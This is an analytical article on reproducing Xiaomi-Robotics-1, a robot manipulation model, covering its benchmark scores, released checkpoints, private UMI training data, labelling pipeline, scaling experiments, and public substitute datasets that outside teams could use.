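The leaderboard figures are identical to those in Xiaomi's paper, so they almost certainly come from the same evaluation and don't count as a second measurement. It is unclear whether anyone outside Xiaomi has published a rerun of the released checkpoints on any of the four benchmarks. Such a rerun should name the exact checkpoint and code version, because other developers often copy Xiaomi's published figure into their own comparisons, and a copied 57.4% can be mistaken for a new measurement.

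Results on another benchmark, RoboTwin, are a reason to test Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in altered scenes. Models attempt RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tasks in both clean and randomised settings. On 10 August the top-ranked model, FastWAM, succeeded in 77.8% of clean episodes but only 1.9% of randomised ones, according to *XPolicyLab*. π0.5's success rate fell much less, from 70.7% to 46.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 ranked eighth, with 62.9% and 18.2%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 wasn't in the top ten, perhaps because nobody had submitted it.

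RoboDojo's generalization tasks also use both kinds of scene, with 25 episodes of each per task. Xiaomi's 17.00% figure combines the two. An outside team could report the results for each separately to see whether the model's score drops similarly.

### Galaxea's package for RoboDojo

Galaxea's release is a useful example of what teams can publish for a benchmark. The download page, OpenGalaxea's *G05 RoboDojo Checkpoints and Training Assets*, has a checkpoint for the simulated tasks and a separate set of files for repeating the training, including the pre-trained weights and the components that convert inputs and movements into tokens. Galaxea has also submitted the code that connects the model to the benchmark.

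A team could therefore re-evaluate G0.5 with the tuned checkpoint or retrain it from the earlier weights. Each download has a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the team's copy produces the same code, the team has the exact file that Galaxea published.

To get access, users must log in, agree to share their contact information and accept the conditions. The RoboDojo demonstrations aren't in the package, but the benchmark's creators offer them separately. OpenGalaxea restricts access to the checkpoint for real robots while it completes the real-world evaluation.

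The announcements of Xiaomi's release don't include such a list for any benchmark, but Xiaomi may have published equivalent files, perhaps with fewer conditions. For someone who only wants to check a RoboDojo score, a clearly labelled checkpoint behind a form is more useful than a freely available one for a different purpose.

### How close a rerun should come

A re-evaluation is unlikely to give exactly the published number unless the scenes, the noise and the software are all identical. With the same weights but different random choices, two full runs should usually agree within these limits:

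| Benchmark | Published success rate | Expected difference between two runs (95% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 74.5% | Up to 2.5 points |
| VLABench | 59.1% | Up to 2.7 points |
| RoboDojo, three seeds | 13.93% | Up to 1.2 points |

A RoboCasa rerun at 72.6% would be consistent with Xiaomi's result, even though it would only match the nearest rival's score. A team rerunning RoboCasa365 needs to know the number of episodes before it can calculate the limit for a consistent score.

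Getting the same score in a re-evaluation would confirm the published result, but Xiaomi could still have chosen the checkpoint because it happened to do well on the same test episodes. Testing with new seeds helps, because luck on the old scenes won't carry over to new ones.

Retraining is the more useful check for most teams, but it takes more than one run because training results also vary. The recipe would look dependable if three RoboCasa training runs led to scores of 73%, 74% and 76%, but if the scores were 60%, 74% and 75%, a team planning to use it would want to know what went wrong in the first run.

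If Xiaomi's tuned checkpoint is available, an outside team should re-evaluate it before retraining. If the checkpoint gets about 74.5% and the team's own retrained version gets 60%, the evaluation pipeline works and the problem is in the training. If both get 60%, the team should first look for a swapped camera or a wrong gripper scale.

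## What cannot be reproduced without Xiaomi's data

Outside teams can re-evaluate and retrain the model from Xiaomi's trained weights, but to reproduce it fully they would need the original recordings, and Xiaomi hasn't announced the release of any of its own. They therefore can't repeat the pre-training on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, to which Xiaomi attributes much of the model's ability. They can still rebuild parts of the process, and public UMI data now amounts to about a tenth of Xiaomi's.

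### The inputs to a full reproduction

| Input | Stage | Status | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 hours of UMI data with machine-written descriptions | Pre-training | Not in the announced release | About 10,000 hours of public UMI data |
| Over 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots | Post-training | Not in the announced release | Public recordings from other robots |
| Over 1,000 hours of hand-labelled UMI data | Post-training | Not in the announced release | Public UMI data with labels |
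| Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID | Post-training | Public | None needed |
| Image-and-text data | Both | Not in the announced release | Public image-and-text collections |
| Original Qwen3-VL weights | Starting point | Public | None needed |
| Pre-training and labelling code | Pre-training | Not in the announced release | New code based on the paper |
| Computing power | Both | Xiaomi gives no figures | Rented GPUs |

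According to Xiaomi's project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the pre-training recordings come from more than 1,700 settings. A chart that The Decoder reproduces shows 2.4 million episodes of more than 260 tasks. The average recording is therefore about two and a half minutes long, and the average task has about 385 hours of recordings. The real distribution is probably much less even, but Xiaomi doesn't give it.

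A hundred people who each recorded for five hours a day would need 200 days to collect as much.

Xiaomi's private robot recordings make up about 72% of the post-training hours but 85% of the samples, so post-training depends on them more than their share of the hours would indicate. If the three public datasets account for the remaining 1,800 hours or so, the training program uses an hour of Xiaomi's robot data about four times as often as an hour of public data.

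The *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* paper gives neither the number of GPUs nor the training time, so the computing power needed is hard to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If an example has 500 tokens, the 4.4-billion-parameter vision-language part needs about 13 trillion operations to train on it. At 400 trillion operations per second, a modern data-centre GPU would take about 3,300 hours to train on one example from every second of the 100,000 hours of data, or about 100,000 hours with thirty examples from every second. Xiaomi used only a fifth of the data in its scaling experiments because computing was limited, which suggests that the true figure isn't near the bottom of this range.

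### What Xiaomi has published since August

Xiaomi doesn't appear to have released the missing data since August. On 22 September, the research list on Xiaomi's robotics site included no dataset or labelling program. Its four entries were Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the image generator Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, the older model Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and that older model's post-training pipeline.

Xiaomi's data is also absent from later work by other researchers. *PDRVLA* (2026), another robot model, combined six UMI datasets from other sources in October. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey dated 18 November, lists 21 UMI datasets, none of them Xiaomi's.

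This evidence is indirect and bears more on the data than on the code. Xiaomi could have added a labelling script to the GitHub repository without announcing it, so a team should check there before writing its own.

### How Xiaomi labelled the recordings

Guo and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, describe the changes in each equal-length clip.

Equal-length clips are easy to automate because nobody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, but a cut can fall in the middle of a movement. If clips last five seconds and a person takes eight seconds to move a pillow from the floor to the sofa, the first clip ends with the pillow in the air. "Put the pillow on the sofa" would be a poor label for that clip, but "the right gripper closes on the pillow and lifts it off the floor" fits. This may be one reason Xiaomi used descriptions in pre-training and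 left commands to post-training.

For post-training, people marked where each action began and ended. Xiaomi then used Qwen3.5 to write the commands for its robot recordings, while people wrote them for the 1,000 hours of UMI data. Xiaomi also removed stretches in which nothing happened.

Labelling 100,000 hours of footage in two weeks means processing about 300 hours of it every hour. At five seconds per clip, the full set would be 72 million clips, or about 60 per second. To keep up, Xiaomi split the work between two groups of threads. One group cut the clips and held them in memory, and the other sent them to Qwen3.5-27B, with hundreds of requests open at once so that the model was never idle.

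An outside team could build a similar pipeline from this account. Processing 2,000 hours of recordings would take less than seven hours at Xiaomi's speed, or about six days with a twentieth of the hardware.

The labels would still differ from Xiaomi's, because the paper gives neither the prompt nor the clip length. It also doesn't report how often the descriptions were wrong. Clip length probably matters a good deal, since a very short clip may show only a gripper drifting to the left, while a long one may contain three actions, one of which the description leaves out. The team could label a few hundred clips at several lengths and have people check the results before choosing a length.

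*RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Tsinghua University study of UMI data, describes another way to label recordings. The researchers used both people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide recordings first by task and then by individual action. Each label specified the hand, the object and the action, and they added paraphrases and shorter versions. A team could label the same recordings by both methods, train one model on each set, and see whether Xiaomi's cheaper labels reduce performance.

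### The scaling experiments

Xiaomi's evidence that more UMI data makes a better robot model comes from scaling experiments in which Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the model.

Guo and colleagues first measured each model's validation error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and recorded movements on recordings kept out of training. The error fell as the amount of data grew. It also fell with model size, but by less, and they concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

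With the two smallest amounts of data, the error fell at first and then rose. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training recordings so closely that it gets worse at new ones. Guo and colleagues stopped those two runs early.

They then post-trained all the models the same way and tested them on real robots in unfamiliar rooms. The tasks were shoe storage, bag packing, table organisation and sofa tidying. They also post-trained one more 5B model directly from the original Qwen3-VL weights.

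| Pre-training data | Model size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5B | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours (12.5%) | 5B | 53% |
| About 5,000 hours (25%) | 5B | Between 53% and 69% |
| About 10,000 hours (50%) | 5B | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours (100%) | 2B | 61% |
| About 20,000 hours (100%) | 5B | 75% |
| About 20,000 hours (100%) | 10B | 79% |

The comparison with no pre-training is the most convincing result. Pre-training on 2,500 hours of UMI data doubled the success rate, although both models had the same robot data. The difference was largest in shoe storage, where the model without pre-training never succeeded and the one pre-trained on 20,000 hours succeeded 75% of the time.

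The benefit may not be the same size for the full model. Guo and colleagues post-trained these models on only a subset of Xiaomi's own robot recordings to limit overfitting, and they don't give the subset's size. A model trained on all 7,200 hours might do better than 26% without any UMI data.

It is also unclear which saved version of the two overfitted models went on to post-training. If it was saved after the error had started to rise, 53% understates what 2,500 hours can do, and the later gains look larger than they should.

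### The 80,000 hours that nobody has measured

The "100%" in Xiaomi's charts means about 20,000 hours of UMI data. The full model was trained on five times as much, and Xiaomi hasn't published its success rate in the home tests. The rise from 26% to 75% is therefore evidence that the first 20,000 hours helped, but it doesn't show what the other 80,000 added.

The results on new tasks and benchmarks don't show whether the other 80,000 hours of pre-training account for a large part of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead or very little of it. Xiaomi compared the model with other companies' models and, in some of the tests, with its own Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which has a different design and training recipe. None of these comparisons included a version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with less pre-training.

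### Whether the gains are running out

Guo and colleagues write that performance "shows no sign of saturation", but acknowledge that the gains get smaller. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points. The next two doublings, to 10,000 hours, added 16 points, an average of 8 each. The last doubling added 6 points.

Measured by the percentage reduction in failures, the benefit of more data was steady. From 2,500 to 10,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 31%, or about 19% per doubling. From 10,000 to 20,000 hours, it fell from 31% to 25%, again about 19%. Shrinking gains in the success rate don't necessarily mean that the data is losing its value, because a model that already succeeds most of the time has fewer failures left to remove.

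If failures kept falling at the same rate up to 100,000 hours of data, the 5B model would fail about 15% of the time. That would be a useful improvement from five times the data, but it is an extrapolation from very few points. The remaining failures could also have causes that more UMI data wouldn't fix, such as the robot's reach or the model's lack of memory.

Chance could easily explain the last step, from 69% to 75%. Guo and colleagues don't give the number of trials per model. If it was 100, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 18 points. Reliably confirming a 6-point gain would take roughly 900 trials per model. Even with 100, chance would be very unlikely to explain the jump from 26% to 53%.

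The home tests show no clear difference between the gains from more data and those from a larger model. Eight times as much data, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, raised the success rate by 22 points, or about 7 per doubling. A model four times as large raised it by 18 points, or about 9 per doubling, though the gains shrank from 14 points to 4 as the model grew. The Decoder reports that more data helped much more than a larger model. That is true of the validation error, but it is true of the success rate only if the comparison includes the model with no pre-training.

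### Comparison with RDT2

Liu and colleagues had asked much the same question about UMI data a few months before Xiaomi. They built about 100 sturdier handheld grippers, with infrared tracking in place of the usual camera-based method, and collected over 10,000 hours of recordings, including data from more than 100 homes. They trained models of four sizes and fitted this formula to the training loss:

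L = 2.11 + 4,375 / N^0.44 + 179 / D^0.225

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of data in tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. Doubling the data reduces the third term by about 14%. Using five times as much data, as Xiaomi did when it moved from its experiments to its full model, reduces that term by about 30%.

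The curve supports Xiaomi's general finding of steady but diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues used each piece of data only once, so overfitting from repeated examples can't have distorted their curve, as it might have in Xiaomi's smaller runs. But they fitted the formula to prediction loss, which averages over all movements. A robot's success can depend on a few critical moments, such as closing the gripper on a glass, and the average gives these little weight. Xiaomi's home tests are more direct evidence of whether a robot succeeds.

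The two studies also treat robot data differently. Liu and colleagues trained RDT2 only on UMI recordings and image-and-text data, then ran it on two types of robot arm that were absent from its training data. This worked because they fitted the arms with the same camera as the handheld recording device and with the gripper that the device was modelled on. They tested simple jobs such as picking up an object, wiping a table and pressing a button, with 256 trials of each. RDT2 managed some of them in unfamiliar scenes, but Liu and colleagues say that the success rate was not high.

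Xiaomi's higher figures come from different tasks and were measured after training on thousands of hours of robot data, so they can't show which team used its UMI data better. They also don't show how well Xiaomi's model would perform without post-training. If Xiaomi has published the pre-trained checkpoint, an outside team could test this on a robot with a gripper and cameras like those in the recordings.

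The RDT2 dataset isn't a straightforward replacement for Xiaomi's data either. Liu and colleagues call it open-source, but in February the *RDT2* project page listed only code and weights for two versions of the model as released. Neither the PDRVLA team nor Ye and colleagues include its recordings in their lists of UMI datasets, so a team should check that it can download them before planning to use them.

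### Public substitutes for the missing recordings

After filtering, the six datasets used in *PDRVLA* contain about 10,259 hours and 1.22 million episodes. Xiaomi's 50% run used roughly the same amount, so an outside team could try to reproduce the part of the scaling curve between 2,500 and 10,000 hours.

One of the six is HiFi-UMI-2K. According to *HiFi-UMI* (2026), it is a 2,000-hour selection from a collection of over 20,000 hours, with written labels and subtask boundaries. It also includes views from both the head and the hands. This probably makes it one of the closer matches to Xiaomi's recordings, which combine handheld grippers with cameras worn by the person.

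*UMI-WM* (2026) lists three other public collections: RealOmni-Open, Daimon-Infinity and FastUMI-100K. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) present FastUMI-100K in the paper of the same name.

| Dataset | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HiFi-UMI-2K | 2,000 hours | Two hands, head and hand cameras, labels |
| FastUMI-100K | About 600 hours | 32 tasks, wrist cameras, text labels |
| RealOmni | 789,800 demonstrations | Two hands, touch sensors |
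| Daimon-Infinity | 274,700 demonstrations | Two hands, touch sensors |

*YUBI* (2026) reports a larger collection, with 54,560 hours of two-handed recordings covering 1,300 tasks. That is more than half of Xiaomi's hours and about five times as many tasks, although the two teams may define a task differently. Ye and colleagues mention another project, AIRoA-0, with 16,151 hours of YUBI data. A team that can obtain either set in full could extend the curve well beyond 10,000 hours.

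For post-training, Ye and colleagues converted recordings from six families of robot datasets into the LeRobot format and marked faulty frames, which left 10,072 hours. Some of this is simulation, but about 5,850 hours come from sources with only physical robots, which is fairly close to Xiaomi's 7,200 hours. The datasets keep their own coordinate conventions and action definitions, so an outside team would still have to convert the movements.

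These substitutes can test Xiaomi's method but not its particular result. The public UMI datasets come from different grippers, cameras and tracking systems, and Ye and colleagues warn that tracking can fail when something blocks the camera or the hand moves fast. If a model trained on them did worse than Xiaomi's, the cause could be the mixture of devices, the choice of tasks, the labels or the method itself.

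### Tests that outside teams can still run

A team with the released training code can repeat a version of the no-pre-training comparison with fairly modest resources. It would fine-tune two models on the same demonstrations, one starting from Xiaomi's checkpoint and the other from the original Qwen3-VL weights with an untrained DiT. The difference in performance would show how much all of Xiaomi's training helps on that team's robot. Separating the effect of UMI data from that of robot data would also require Xiaomi's pre-trained checkpoint.

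Outside teams can run a related test with a small amount of UMI data. *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026) presents about 40 hours of handheld recordings of three tasks. Its developers fine-tuned π0.5 and another open model on mixtures consisting mostly of this data, and a robot then put an orange in a bowl. Fine-tuning Xiaomi's checkpoint on the same recordings would show whether, after so much UMI pre-training, it learns from handheld data faster than π0.5 does.

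A better-funded laboratory could pre-train the 2B model on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 hours of public UMI data, post-train each version on the same public robot data, and test each with several hundred trials. It should draw the 2,500-hour set twice, once from many places and once from a few. Xiaomi doesn't say how it selected its smaller sets, so its curve can't separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more variety. A team about to record its own data needs to know which of these to pay for.

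The missing comparison between 20,000 and 100,000 hours of pre-training data would be easy only with Xiaomi's help. Xiaomi should already have a 5B model pre-trained on each amount, if the full model comes in that size. If it published both checkpoints, even without the recordings, an outside team could post-train them on the same robot data and measure what the additional 80,000 hours contributed.
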